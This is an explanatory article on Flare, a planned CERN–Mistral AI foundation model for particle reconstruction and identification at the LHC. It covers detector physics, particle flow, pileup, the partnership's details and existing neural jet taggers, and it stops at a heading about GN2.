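# Flare: CERN and Mistral AI's planned foundation model for reconstructing and identifying particles at the Large Hadron Collider

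## How do detector signals become particles?

Flare is a planned neural network for particle physics. CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva that operates the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), and the French AI company Mistral AI announced it in October 2026. They intend it to take over the work of a long chain of separate programs that turn electrical signals in a detector into a list of particles. This work includes reconstruction, which measures each particle's momentum and energy, and identification, which determines its type, such as electron, muon or photon.

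The LHC accelerates two beams of protons around a 27-kilometre ring and makes them cross inside large detectors, including the two general-purpose ones, ATLAS and CMS. The protons travel in bunches, and an event is one recorded crossing of two bunches, with all the resulting detector signals. The particles that physicists most want to study, such as the Higgs boson and the top quark, decay long before they reach any sensor. Only a few kinds of lighter, longer-lived particles reach the sensors: electrons, muons (heavier relatives of the electron), photons, neutrinos, and hadrons, which consist of quarks and include protons, neutrons and pions. Physicists have to work back from these to the particles that decayed. They measure energy and momentum in GeV; the mass of a proton corresponds to a little under 1 GeV.

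### What each layer records

Both detectors consist of nested cylinders of different materials around the beam pipe, and each material stops or registers different particles. *Particle-flow reconstruction and global event description with the CMS detector* (CMS Collaboration, 2017) most fully describes how the layers work together.

The tracker is the innermost layer of the detector. A charged particle that crosses one of its thin silicon sensors leaves a small signal, called a hit, and continues almost undisturbed. A magnet bends the particle's path, and the radius of the curve gives the momentum across the beam direction, $p_T = 0.3\,B\,R$, with $p_T$ in GeV, the field $B$ in tesla and the radius $R$ in metres. In the 3.8-tesla field of CMS, a particle with a $p_T$ of 20 GeV follows a curve with a radius of about 17.5 metres, so it is only 5 cm from a straight-line path when it reaches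 the next layer. The crystals in that layer are 2.2 cm wide, so 5 cm is just enough to separate the particle from a photon that started in the same direction.

Those crystals form the electromagnetic calorimeter. A calorimeter absorbs particles and measures their energy. Electrons and photons stop in the crystals after setting off a shower, a cascade of electrons and photons with progressively lower energy. Hadrons mostly get through to the hadronic calorimeter behind it, where layers of metal and plastic scintillator absorb them. Muons pass through both calorimeters and leave hits in the muon chambers outside, while neutrinos leave no signal in any part of the detector.

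| Particle | Tracker | Electromagnetic calorimeter | Hadronic calorimeter | Muon system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron | hits on a curved path | nearly all its energy | little or nothing | nothing |
| Photon | nothing | nearly all its energy | little or nothing | nothing |
| Charged hadron | hits on a curved path | often part of its energy | most of its energy | rarely anything |
| Neutral hadron | nothing | often part of its energy | most of its energy | rarely anything |
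| Muon | hits on a curved path | a faint trace | a faint trace | hits |
| Neutrino | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |

The table simplifies what happens in the detector. About two thirds of hadrons start to shower in the CMS crystals, before they reach the layer that should absorb them. At the angles where the tracker is thickest, a photon has about an 85% chance of turning into an electron and a positron inside it, and a hadron has about a 20% chance of hitting a nucleus and breaking up into other particles. Much of the software's complexity comes from handling these cases.

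### Hits to tracks, cells to clusters

A track is the path of one charged particle, fitted through its hits. The usual procedure has three steps, which Vourliotis (2026) describes for CMS in *A heterogeneous and vectorized sequence for the HL-LHC full tracking reconstruction*. Seeding picks small groups of hits that could lie on one curve. Building extends each seed using a method called a Kalman filter. The program extrapolates the curve to the next layer, searches for a hit near the predicted point, uses that hit to correct the curve, and repeats the process at the next layer. If several hits fit, the program follows several candidates. Fitting then calculates momentum, direction and point of origin from the complete set of hits. A point where several tracks meet is called a vertex, and it marks where protons collided or a particle decayed.

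The main difficulty in finding tracks is deciding how strict the search should be. An early CMS program required at least eight hits per track and found only 70–80% of charged pions above 1 GeV, compared with 99% of isolated muons. When the developers lowered both the required number of hits and the minimum momentum, up to 80% of the resulting tracks were false, formed from random hits that happened to line up. They therefore ran the search ten times. The early passes accept only the clearest tracks and remove their hits, and the later passes search the remaining hits with looser rules.

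Missed tracks cause errors in later steps of the reconstruction, because a charged hadron without a track looks like a neutral one, with a much worse energy measurement and a slightly wrong direction. The CMS Collaboration estimated that losing 20% of the tracks would double the apparent share of neutral hadrons in a jet and make the jet's energy and angle about 50% less precise.

In the calorimeters the raw material is energy per cell. The CMS program takes as seeds the cells that exceed a threshold and all their neighbours, then adds adjoining cells that stand out from the electronic noise. If two particles landed close together, one such patch contains two seeds, and the program has to divide the energy between them. It treats each particle as a Gaussian bump of fixed width $\sigma$ and gives bump $i$ the following fraction of the energy in cell $j$:

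$$f_{ji} = \frac{A_i\, e^{-d_{ji}^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_k A_k\, e^{-d_{jk}^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

Here $A_i$ is the energy of the bump and $d_{ji}$ is its distance from the cell. The program uses these fractions to recompute every bump's energy and centre, and repeats the two steps until the values converge. The results are calorimeter clusters.

### Particle flow, with numbers

A charged pion typically leaves both a track and calorimeter clusters, so adding all track momenta to all cluster energies would count it twice. Using the calorimeters alone avoids this but discards the tracker's measurement, which is more precise except at high energy. The CMS tracker measures the momentum of a 10 GeV pion to about 1%, or 0.1 GeV. The calorimeters have a relative resolution of $110\%/\sqrt{E} \oplus 9\%$, where $\oplus$ means adding in quadrature, which at 10 GeV is 36%, or 3.6 GeV. At high energy the calorimeters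 are more precise, because momentum is hard to determine from a nearly straight track. Based on the design figures in *Jet reconstruction and performance using particle flow with the ATLAS Detector* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2017), the two instruments are equally precise at roughly 145 GeV.

Particle flow reconstruction combines tracks and clusters into one list of particles for the whole event. The CMS version extrapolates each track into the calorimeters and links it to a cluster if the track lands inside the cluster's area. Linked elements form blocks, usually of only a handful of elements. Within each block, the program first identifies muons and removes their tracks and deposits, then does the same for electrons and isolated photons. It identifies hadrons and the remaining photons last, by comparing energies.

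Suppose a track of 10 GeV points to a cluster in the hadronic calorimeter with a calibrated energy of 18 GeV, and the electromagnetic calorimeter in front is empty. The excess is 8 GeV. At 18 GeV the resolution formula gives an uncertainty of 4.9 GeV, so the excess is larger than the measurement error. The program records a charged hadron of 10 GeV, with the momentum and direction of the track, and a neutral hadron of about 8 GeV. (Had there been energy in the electromagnetic calorimeter, some or all of the excess would have become a photon.)

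If the cluster is 13 GeV instead, the excess of 3 GeV is smaller than the uncertainty of 4.1 GeV, so the program records no neutral particle. It averages the track and calorimeter measurements of the charged hadron, weighted by precision, and gets 10.00 GeV because the track is much more precise. Particle flow improves the energy measurement here, since the calorimeter alone would have given 13 GeV. In the 18 GeV case, the total stays at 18 GeV, but particle flow attributes 10 GeV of it to a charged particle with a known direction and origin.

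Either answer can be wrong. In the first case, a lone 10 GeV pion could have produced the whole 18 GeV through an upward fluctuation of its shower, which would happen about 1% of the time if the errors were Gaussian. In the second, a real 3 GeV neutral hadron would have been missed. To handle the same ambiguity, ATLAS's program instead chooses between the track and the calorimeter for each particle. If it chooses the track, it goes through the calorimeter cell by cell and subtracts the average energy that such a particle deposits.

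The CMS Collaboration's method accepts some identification errors by design. It labels every cluster in the electromagnetic calorimeter that has no associated track as a photon. This rule is reasonable because photons carry about 25% of a jet's energy, while neutral hadrons leave only 3% of it in that layer. In the collaboration's example, a simulated jet of five particles, the rule misidentifies a neutral kaon that stops in the electromagnetic calorimeter. The kaon is also assigned too little energy, because the calibration for photons differs from that for hadrons.

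### Jets, tags and missing momentum

Each quark or gluon turns into a narrow spray of hadrons and photons, called a jet, before it reaches the detector. A heavy particle that decays while moving fast also produces a jet. On average, charged hadrons carry 65% of a jet's energy, photons 25% and neutral hadrons 10%. Physicists once measured jets with calorimeters alone, but the tracker is also important because it measures the charged particles.

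Jet clustering gathers the particles of the list into such sprays. The standard method, anti-$k_T$, computes for each pair of particles

$$d_{ij} = \min\left(p_{T,i}^{-2},\, p_{T,j}^{-2}\right)\frac{\Delta R_{ij}^2}{R^2}$$

where $\Delta R_{ij}$ is the angular distance between them and $R$ a chosen jet radius, often 0.4. It merges the pair with the smallest value and starts again. When some object's own $p_{T,i}^{-2}$ is smaller than every remaining distance, that object is a finished jet. Energetic particles have small values and therefore absorb their neighbours first, so that jets grow outwards from a hard core.

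Jet tagging then asks what started the jet. Hadrons that contain a bottom quark fly a measurable distance before they decay, and their decay products form tracks that miss the collision point slightly. A tagger for bottom quarks uses those small displacements, together with the jet's other particles. (Most taggers are now neural networks.)

The program calculates missing momentum last. The colliding protons have almost no sideways momentum, so the sideways momenta of everything that comes out should cancel. The program adds up the sideways momenta of the particles it has listed and reverses the sign, $\vec p_T^{\,\mathrm{miss}} = -\sum_i \vec p_{T,i}$. A large result can come from a neutrino, an unknown invisible particle, or a mistake in any earlier step. CMS found that badly measured muons were the most common cause of large false values, so its program goes back to suspicious muons at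 the end and changes their identity or momentum if this cuts the missing momentum by at least half.

### What the particle list leaves out

Every step after particle flow uses the list of particles as its description of the event. In *Machine-learned particle flow as a foundation model for collider physics*, Mokhtar, Pata and colleagues (2026) call the traditional steps "modular and disconnected" and point out that the finer correlations among detector signals are no longer directly accessible once the list exists.

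In the list, the 8 GeV neutral hadron from the example is an entry with a type, an energy and a direction. A jet tagger cannot determine from those values that the energy came from subtracting a precise 10 GeV from an imprecise 18 GeV, or that there is about a one per cent chance the hadron never existed. A kaon with a clean cluster of its own would look the same. The list also omits the shape of the cluster and any second-best interpretation that the program considered and dropped.

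Physicists choose by hand which extra information to keep. A particle's energy and momentum don't include the track displacements used for bottom-quark tagging, so physicists had to derive these from the tracks and pass them along separately. CMS also stores the history of its electron and photon decisions, which lets an analyst choose a different interpretation without running particle flow again. These additions work, but each covers only what someone expected to need. The argument for a single learned model such as Flare rests largely on the hope that it would carry such information forward without anyone specifying it.

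### Pileup

Each bunch holds so many protons that when two bunches cross, many collisions happen at once. Usually at most one is of interest. The others are called pileup, and their particles overlap in the detector with those from the collision of interest. Calorimeter signals also last long enough for remnants of earlier crossings to mix with signals from the current one.

The designers of the ATLAS tracker planned for 20 to 25 collisions per crossing, according to the ATLAS Collaboration's *Track and Vertex Reconstruction with the ATLAS Inner Detector* (2026). The average was 34 in 2015–2018, and the most common value after 2022 exceeded 60. The LHC shut down in June 2026 for conversion into the High-Luminosity LHC (HL-LHC), which is due to start in 2030. CERN (2026) expects between 140 and 200 collisions per crossing there, and the ATLAS Collaboration's *ATLAS enters the high-luminosity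 era* (2026) gives a figure of around 200. The accelerator's schedule, listed by Mounet, Tomás and colleagues in *Validation of the new HL–LHC baseline and alternative operational scenarios*, rises more slowly, from 101 in 2030 to 132 in 2031, 150 in 2032 and 2033, and 180 only from 2040. So 200 is best read as the load the detectors must be able to handle, and the number of collisions should be well below that in the first years.

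The first effect of more collisions is slower tracking. Tripling the collisions from 60 to 180 roughly triples the hits, but it multiplies the possible pairs of hits by nine and the possible triplets by 27, before geometry rules most of them out. Tracking was already the most computationally demanding part of ATLAS's full reconstruction in 2015–2018, according to *Software Performance of the ATLAS Track Reconstruction for LHC Run 3* (2023). At a pileup of 200, Vourliotis expects about 10,000 tracks from 100,000 hits in each CMS event. Up to 80% of the seeds produced by the older CMS method would then be false, and the method would take about half the computing resources allotted to the software trigger, the fast selection that decides which events to keep.

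Accuracy also falls, because more hits line up by chance and look like tracks. Real tracks point back to a vertex, so a program can discard charged particles that came from the wrong collision. Photons and neutral hadrons leave no tracks, so it is much harder to remove energy from other collisions from the 35% of a jet's energy that they carry. In the worked example, part of the 8 GeV excess might have come from another collision.

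Conventional methods are still improving. ATLAS reports high efficiency and few false tracks at up to 80 simultaneous collisions. CMS has rebuilt its trigger tracking for the HL-LHC around a single pass, and at a simulated pileup of 200 its new main seeding program keeps false seeds below 10%. The whole trigger reconstruction takes 9% less time on ordinary processors and 33% less with graphics processors (GPUs). A new method has to beat these figures, more than those of the old reconstruction chain. The hardware is changing too. CERN's *The road to HiLumi* (2026) reports that technicians have already removed the old CMS tracker from the detector, and ATLAS is building a sensor system that times tracks to within 30 to 50 trillionths of a second to separate collisions that overlap in space.

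### The machine-learning terms

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. It passes its input through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. Training means showing the network examples, measuring the error of its output, and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The inner layers produce lists of numbers, called latent representations, that describe a particle, jet or event.

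A transformer is the type of network behind today's language models. Its input is a set of tokens, which can be pieces of words or, in physics, particles or hits. In each layer, the network computes a weight for every pair of tokens and updates each token with a weighted mixture of all the others, an operation called attention. It could therefore update a track using information from the cluster the track points to, without an explicit rule for linking the two. The drawback is the number of weights to compute, since 100,000 hits make 10 billion pairs.

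Pretraining is a first, long round of training on a large, general dataset. Often the training task is made from the data itself, and the network has to fill in particles hidden from it or predict the next token. *Foundation models for high-energy physics* (Hallin, 2025) reviews collider models that pretrain this way and others that learn to classify labelled jets.

Fine-tuning is a later, shorter round of training for one task, starting from the pretrained weights. Moneta (2026) explains in the CERN lecture *Foundation Models for High Energy Physics* that the large shared part of the network (the backbone) already holds general features of the data, and only a small added part (the head) needs labelled examples and new training. Today, LHC physicists mostly train a separate model from scratch for each task.

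A foundation model is pretrained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. For collider physics, Hallin adds the testable condition that the model must do better on the later task than the same network without pretraining.

### Where the right answers come from

To learn reconstruction from examples, a network needs a label, or correct answer, for each one. Real collisions have no labels because nobody knows which particle caused a given hit, how 18 GeV in a cluster was divided between two hadrons, or how much momentum a neutrino carried away.

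Simulation supplies all of this because it works in the opposite direction, from particles to signals. A generator program first produces a list of particles according to the theory. A second program, usually Geant4, then follows each particle through a detailed model of the detector and calculates the signals, a step called full simulation. Physicists then overlay extra collisions as pileup. Because the particles are known from the start, the software can record how much energy each one deposited in every cell, as it did when ATLAS tested its particle flow algorithm. Hallin says most other fields lack such a supply of good labelled data.

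The labels still involve some choice, because when two particles contribute hits to one track, someone has to decide which particle the track belongs to. CMS required half of the hits to match in its 2017 paper and requires more than 75% in its 2026 tracking study, so the same track can count as correct in one and false in the other. Simulating rare processes also takes a lot of computing, and simulation only approximates the real detector.

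But reconstruction depended on simulation before neural networks, too. CMS used simulated neutral kaons to calibrate its hadron clusters, the step that turns a raw signal into the "18 GeV" of the example. It then checked the result on real, isolated charged hadrons, whose tracks give an independent measurement of the same energy. The calibration matters most for neutral hadrons, which have no tracks, so the check applies to them only to the extent that they shower like charged hadrons.

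## What have CERN and Mistral announced?

CERN announced on 15 October 2026, in *CERN and Mistral join forces to accelerate AI for science*, that it had signed a statement of intent with Mistral AI. The two plan a long-term partnership on foundation models for science, starting with high-energy physics. Such a statement normally records a shared aim and leaves money, staff and deadlines to later agreements. NEWSru.co.il pointed out in *CERN и Mistral разрабатывают специальную модель ИИ для изучения элементарных частиц* (2026) that the partners had no finished technology to show.

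CERN and Mistral mainly want to build "a single pretrained Large Physics Model", trained on billions of simulated proton-proton collisions at the LHC. CERN calls it the first foundation model for collider physics, although physicists have already built smaller ones for jets. In the release, CERN also cites its roughly one exabyte (a million terabytes) of stored real LHC data as a reason why it is a good place to develop AI, but doesn't say that the model will train on any of this data.

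The name Flare does not appear in the release. NEWSru.co.il used it three days later, and *Physics Today* spelled it FLARE in November. Neither said whether the name stands for anything. The project is unrelated to FLArE, a proposed neutrino detector at the LHC.

### The four tasks

CERN lists four uses for the model: reconstructing collisions, identifying particles, flagging unexpected signals and evaluating future detector designs. The current chain of programs already does the first two.

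The third task is anomaly detection. In most LHC searches, physicists look for one predicted particle and select events that match the traces it would leave in the detector. An anomaly search instead ranks events by how badly they fit known processes, so it can pick up something that nobody predicted. A model trained on billions of simulated ordinary collisions would be a natural starting point because it has learned what they look like. But a faulty sensor or a mistake in the simulation can also make real events look unusual.

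Detector design, unlike the others, concerns machines that do not exist yet. Physicists can study a proposed detector only in simulation, and how precisely it would measure a Higgs boson depends on the reconstruction software as well as the hardware. Conventional software has many settings that suit one detector, such as the thresholds and the bump width $\sigma$ in the CMS clustering. Designers have to retune these for every new layout, or the comparison will be unfair to that layout. A pretrained model that adapted quickly to a new layout would make such comparisons take less work. In its *Strategic Framework for Artificial Intelligence at CERN*, which covers 2026 to 2030, CERN expects AI to open up design options that manual and purely simulation-based methods can't reach. The framework does not describe how Flare would do this.

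### Would Flare replace the present software?

Reuters first reported, in *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026), that the partners wanted the model "to replace the specialised algorithms now used to reconstruct and identify particles". In a longer version of the story, online about two hours later, Reuters wrote that the model was meant to replace "some specialised algorithms". Reuters did not explain the change.

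CERN's own release does not contain the word "replace". In it, CERN says that machine learning has long improved individual steps of the chain, and that foundation models "offer the potential to build on these advances". "These advances" refers to the progress made with machine learning, and CERN does not commit there to keeping the existing programs in use. CERN also wants the model to learn "across the whole reconstruction chain", which seems to have little point if every old program keeps running beside it. Replacement would also fit CERN's AI strategy, in which CERN expects progress in AI to "replace, simplify, or retire existing approaches where appropriate".

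So the second Reuters version is probably the fairest summary, but how much "some" covers depends on a design choice that CERN and Mistral have not announced. If Flare takes tracks and calorimeter clusters as its input, it would replace particle flow and the steps after it, and the experiments would still need their tracking and clustering programs. If it starts from raw hits and cell energies, it could also replace those programs, including the compute-intensive tracking, but it would have to process far more input for each event.

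### Jets first, then the whole event

The most detailed account so far is Duncombe (2026), *CERN unveils plans for AI foundation model to tackle particle physics*, a *Physics Today* article from 30 November. Duncombe interviewed Maurizio Pierini, CERN's AI lead, who described two phases: the team will first build a foundation model for jets, then extend it to data from the entire collision event.

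Duncombe names three existing jet models on which Flare can build: OmniLearn, HEP-JEPA and OmniJet-α. They start from the particles inside a jet, so tracking, clustering and particle flow must already have finished, or a simulation must have stood in for them. If Flare's first phase works the same way, it will improve jet tagging and related tasks but leave the reconstruction chain as it is. The learning across the whole chain that CERN described in its October announcement would then depend on the second phase.

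Pierini told Duncombe that this phase was a "high-risk, high-gain" project with a big investment, and that "maybe it doesn't work". He hopes for a learned latent representation of the whole event that could be "basically the starting point of every analysis". Analyses today start from the particle list, and this representation might keep some of the information that the list leaves out.

Pierini said that Flare's complexity should match that of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI presented in 2020. Duncombe does not report what Pierini meant by complexity. If he meant the number of parameters, Flare would have about 175 billion. That size would be unremarkable for a company that trains language models, but it would be a huge step for particle physics, because physicists at a CERN workshop in September 2025 proposed scaling up CMS's networks to 1 billion parameters as a project for the coming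 years.

Duncombe also reports that Flare "will have between 1 trillion to 10 trillion tokens", depending on the algorithm. This presumably refers to the amount of training data, since a network contains parameters rather than tokens, and it would be more than GPT-3 used. The tenfold range makes sense if the team hasn't decided what a token will be, because a collision yields far more tokens if each token is a hit than if each is a particle. Sascha Caron, a physicist at Radboud University and at Nikhef, the Dutch institute for subatomic physics, believes that CERN could now build one of the largest scientific AI models. Caron is a member of the ATLAS collaboration but is not directly involved in Flare.

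### Earlier plans

The idea of one pretrained model for many collider tasks predates the partnership. Golling and Heinrich (2024), in *WG1*, presented it in May 2024 to EuCAIF, a European network for AI in fundamental physics. They proposed pretraining one model on a large unlabelled dataset of tracks, calorimeter clusters, calorimeter hits and muon tracks, then fine-tuning it for jet tagging, pileup removal, particle flow, anomaly detection and whole-event analysis. Their proposal included every task on CERN's list except detector design.

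At CERN, the process began in 2025 with a request from the committee that advises the CERN Council on science policy. The management set up a task force, and the research departments collected project ideas for it. Physicists presented many of these ideas in five-minute talks at CERN's *AI RCS Strategy Workshop* in September 2025. One talk, *Large Physics Model* (Wuchterl, 2025), proposed "a foundation model for HEP data reconstructions and analysis with CMS data" (HEP is high-energy physics), with work at three levels.

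At the jet level, a network would learn patterns from unlabelled data, and physicists would then fine-tune it for particular tasks. Wuchterl wanted to use unlabelled data so that differences between simulated and real collisions would not affect the pretraining. At the event level, a model would start from local clusters in the detector, perform particle flow, and serve as the base for more specialised algorithms. At the analysis level, another model would take the reconstructed objects, such as jets and electrons, and learn a representation of the event for selecting and interpreting collisions.

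The proposal was small for such a broad aim. Wuchterl estimated that the work would take three years, asked for three PhD students and two fellows, and said no one was available yet. The proposal also requested roughly 10 to 100 Nvidia H100 or A100 chips, graphics processors used to train large AI models, for at least six months a year.

Flare may have grown out of this proposal, but no published statement connects the two. The link is an inference from their shared name and similar content. The first two levels match Pierini's two phases, and his hope that every analysis could start from Flare's event representation resembles the third level. However, Wuchterl wrote about CMS only, while Duncombe describes a model that can work across experiments. The proposal's jet model was also meant to learn from unlabelled data to avoid the flaws of simulation, whereas CERN and Mistral have announced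 training on simulated collisions. If Flare did grow out of the proposal, either this part of the plan changed or CERN has left it out of its public description.

Other physicists at the workshop preferred a different approach. Peter McKeown of CERN proposed a sequence of smaller particle-flow algorithms, some learned and some conventional, that would reconstruct particles from hits in stages. McKeown argued that a single network covering the whole task is hard to validate, may fail on kinds of events absent from its training data, and cannot process every hit in a very finely divided detector. With a sequence, physicists can trace an error to one algorithm and retrain only that part when the detector changes. Flare's designers will have to answer these objections, and Pierini's caution about the second phase suggests that they take them seriously.

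### How much money CERN has for AI

Pierini's May 2026 slides, *Towards a CERN AI Strategy*, report that CERN received 160 submissions after the workshop and chose eight work packages. The second is titled "Particle Flow & Foundation Models". The others range from pattern recognition and fast simulation to accelerator control and AI for theoretical physics.

CERN's new management took over in January 2026 and put the Chief Information Officer in charge of coordinating AI. It requested about 8 million Swiss francs a year for five years to cover staff, licences and infrastructure. Pierini hoped to receive about half of that. Even if the eight packages shared 4 million francs equally and nothing went elsewhere, each would have only half a million a year, enough to pay a few researchers.

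Pierini wrote in the same slides that "ambitions should be proportional to funds and partnerships", and that CERN should therefore use the appeal of its name to build collaborations with major AI companies. Under the heading "Going beyond this plan", he listed the large-scale training of custom foundation models as something such partners could make possible. So CERN's own budget request in May did not cover a model of the size now under discussion. The agreement with Mistral followed five months later and closely fits the kind of partnership he described.

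### What Mistral brings

In the release, CERN says in broad terms that it brings its knowledge of physics, its scientific data and its experience with large-scale computing, while Mistral brings its experience in training large models. In *Mistral 3*, heise online reported that Mistral's largest third-generation model has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time, and that the company trained it on about 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. That is at least 30 times as many chips as in Wuchterl's request, and the H200 is a newer type.

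Mistral's location also counted. Pierini told Duncombe that Mistral "is the only company at this level that you have in Europe", and CERN's AI strategy favours partnerships that strengthen the technological competitiveness and sovereignty of its member states, most of which are European. The two organisations had been in contact before. Thomas (2025) presented the company's models at CERN in October 2025, in *Building a sovereign system with Mistral AI*.

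Mistral's statement on the partnership is a short quotation in CERN's release. Johannes Brandstetter, Mistral's Vice-President of AI for Engineering, says the company is proud to explore what large AI models can do for "the growing complexity of particle physics". Brandstetter joined Mistral in May 2026, when it bought Emmi AI, an Austrian company he had co-founded. Emmi's team has more than 30 researchers and engineers, according to Mistral AI's *Emmi joins Mistral to accelerate the AI-native industry* (2026). Mistral expected the purchase to help mainly with industrial engineering, but its research plans also included "advancing our understanding of fundamental physics".

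Emmi specialises in engineering simulation, a different field from particle physics. To work out how air flows around a car, engineers divide the space into millions of cells and use a program called a solver to solve the equations of fluid motion in each one. This can take hours or weeks. *Introducing physics AI at Mistral* (2026) describes networks that learn from solvers' results and then predict the flow around a new shape within seconds. In *Building the Frontier Lab for Industrial Engineering*, Brandstetter (2026) traces his own work back to similar research on neural networks that learn to solve partial differential equations.

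These networks predict an effect from a known cause. Reconstruction instead infers the cause from its effects, and several sets of particles may explain the same signals. It must also output a list of separate particles, whose length isn't known in advance, rather than a continuous field such as airflow. The publications Mistral lists in *Physics AI research that's shaping the industry* (2026) cover aircraft wings, cars, fusion plasmas and industrial processes, but not collider data.

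Some of the skills should still carry over. One of Emmi's networks, AB-UPT, handles 140 million cells of air around a vehicle on a single graphics processor. No network could compute attention between all pairs of so many cells, so Emmi's researchers must have found a way to avoid this, and a transformer faces the same problem with 100,000 hits. Evaluating detector designs also resembles Emmi's work for manufacturers, who want to compare thousands of variants without fully simulating each one. It is not public whether Emmi's former staff will work on Flare, though Brandstetter spoke for Mistral.

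### Two meanings of "Large Physics Model"

The term has an older and broader meaning. In *Large physics models*, Barman, Caron and colleagues (2025) used it for AI systems based on foundation models, such as large language models, and adapted to physics research. Such a system could work alone or with specialised tools, for example for manipulating formulas or analysing experimental and simulated data. The speakers at a seminar hosted at CERN compared the idea in their abstract to ChatGPT-like tools that the scientific community would own and develop. A physicist could ask such a system to derive an equation or summarise what is known about a particle. Flare, as CERN describes it, would instead learn from collisions to identify particles and jets or flag unusual events.

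In a talk, Caron (2025) discussed foundation models for LHC data and, in a later part, Large Physics Models as a separate idea. CERN's announcement uses the name "Large Physics Model" for a foundation model for LHC data, which has already caused confusion. In *CERN en Mistral sluiten verbond in kunstmatige intelligentie*, a news item published the day after the announcement, Nikhef explained that Large Physics Models learn from measurements, analyses, publications and theory to help answer questions about physics. That is a fair account of what Barman, Caron and colleagues proposed, but CERN's release mentions only simulated collisions as training material.

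### What the partners have not disclosed

Reuters reported on the first day that CERN and Mistral had given no budget or timetable. Several technical and legal questions also remain unanswered, though earlier plans and CERN's AI strategy offer some clues.

| Undisclosed | What is known so far |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Pierini's token estimate depends on "the algorithm", so the team may not have chosen one by late November 2026 |
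| Parameter count | Complexity like GPT-3's, which would mean about 175 billion if Pierini was referring to parameters |
| Budget | CERN hoped for about 4 million francs a year for its whole AI plan; Mistral's share is unknown |
| Timetable | Wuchterl estimated three years for the 2025 proposal; the HL-LHC is due to start in 2030 |
| Computing site | CERN's strategy relies on outside suppliers and supercomputing centres, including the EU's EuroHPC programme, for hardware that CERN lacks |
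| Licence | CERN wants AI capabilities that "can serve the whole physics community and be shared" |

The last entry quotes Enrica Porcari, CERN's Chief Information Officer, who stops short of promising to publish the model. CERN could still share Flare only with the LHC experiments. Full publication seems more likely, since CERN's strategy favours open-source release and Mistral published its third-generation models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. However, CERN's strategy makes an exception for critical assets and data.

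CERN's announcement also does not name any experiment that has agreed to adopt Flare. ATLAS and CMS are separate collaborations, and each decides what goes into its own reconstruction software. In his slides from May, Pierini wrote that the collaborations should take a strong part in shared AI projects so that they can adopt the results once these are mature.

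## Which specialised machine-learning tools do the experiments use now?

ATLAS and CMS already use neural networks in many steps of reconstruction and identification, so Flare has to outperform those networks as well as the conventional programs. The existing networks are hardest to outperform in jet tagging, where Flare's developers plan to start. Tracking networks are mostly still under study. Very small networks in the trigger have already selected events during data taking.

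### How physicists score a tagger

A jet tagger gives each jet a score, and physicists keep the jets that score above a chosen threshold. Two numbers describe the result:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{wanted jets that pass}}{\text{all wanted jets}}, \qquad \text{rejection} = \frac{\text{all background jets}}{\text{background jets that pass}}$$

A rejection of 100 means that one background jet in 100 passes. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 bottom-quark jets and 100,000 jets from light quarks and gluons. A tagger with 70% efficiency and a rejection of 100 keeps 700 bottom jets and 1,000 light ones, so most of the selected jets are background. Doubling the rejection at the same efficiency leaves 500 light jets, and the bottom jets become the majority. A stricter threshold raises the rejection but lowers the efficiency, so a rejection figure means little without the corresponding efficiency.

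The sensitivity of a search is roughly proportional to the signal divided by the square root of the background, so halving the background improves sensitivity by a factor of about 1.4. Qu, Li and Qian (2022) point out in *Particle Transformer for Jet Tagging* that the LHC would otherwise have to run twice as long to get the same improvement.

### From summary variables to particle clouds

For years, ATLAS tagged bottom jets in two stages. Several specialised algorithms condensed the tracks into a few quantities, such as the mass of a displaced vertex, and a classifier combined these into one score. Some classifiers were boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Later classifiers were neural networks, including DL1r, which got part of its input from a recurrent network that processes tracks one at a time and keeps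 a running memory. Its successor, DL1d, improved performance by a factor of 1.3.

CMS's taggers developed similarly, from a simple likelihood ratio to DeepJet (Sarkar, 2024, *Run 3 performance and advances in heavy-flavor jet tagging in CMS*). DeepJet, the main CMS tagger by the end of the 2015–2018 run, applied convolutional and recurrent layers to the individual particles of the jet.

A recurrent network needs its input in some order, but the particles in a jet have no natural order. Physicists also tried to treat jets as images, with energy as brightness, but more than 90% of the pixels were blank. Qu and Gouskos (2019), in *ParticleNet*, instead treated the jet as a "particle cloud", an unordered set of particles. Their network links each particle $i$ to its $k = 16$ nearest neighbours and updates its list of features $x_i$ as follows:

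$$x_i' = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} h\left(x_i,\; x_{i_j} - x_i\right)$$

Here $x_{i_j}$ are the features of neighbour $j$, and $h$ is a small neural network, the same one for every pair. The formula takes an average, so the order of the particles doesn't affect the result. ParticleNet applies this step three times. The first time, a particle's neighbours are those flying in similar directions. After that, they are the particles nearest to it in the network's latent representation, so the network can link two particles from opposite sides of the jet if their features are similar.

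In simulated tests where taggers correctly identified 50% of top-quark jets, ParticleNet mistook about one in 10,526 background jets for a top-quark jet, compared with one in 2,907 for the convolutional design of an earlier CMS tagger. CMS adopted ParticleNet early in the 2022–2026 run and also used it to make the first observation at a hadron collider of Z bosons decaying to charm quarks.

### Attention between particles

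Particle Transformer, or ParT, drops the limit of 16 neighbours and uses attention between all particles in the jet. To find the weights, the network computes three short lists of numbers for each particle: a query, a key and a value. The product of one particle's query and another's key gives a raw weight for the pair. A function called softmax converts these raw weights into positive fractions that add up to one, which the network then uses to average the values. Qu and colleagues added one term, $U$, to the standard formula:

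$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}} + U\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, keys and values of all particles, and $d$ is the length of a query. $U$ depends on four physical quantities for each pair: the angle between the particles, their relative transverse momentum, the softer particle's share of the momentum, and the mass of the pair. All four follow from energies and momenta that the network already receives, but including $U$ raised the rejection in the same test with top-quark jets from 17,699 to 32,787.

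So known physics helped even with 100 million training jets. This matters for Flare because a transformer copied directly from language modelling would lack a term encoding that physics. However, ParT's advantage over ParticleNet also depended on the large dataset. On an older benchmark with 1.2 million training jets, the two networks performed about equally well when trained from scratch. All these jets came from a fast, simplified detector simulation without pileup, so the background rejections would be lower in a real experiment.

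### GN2 and its extra tasks

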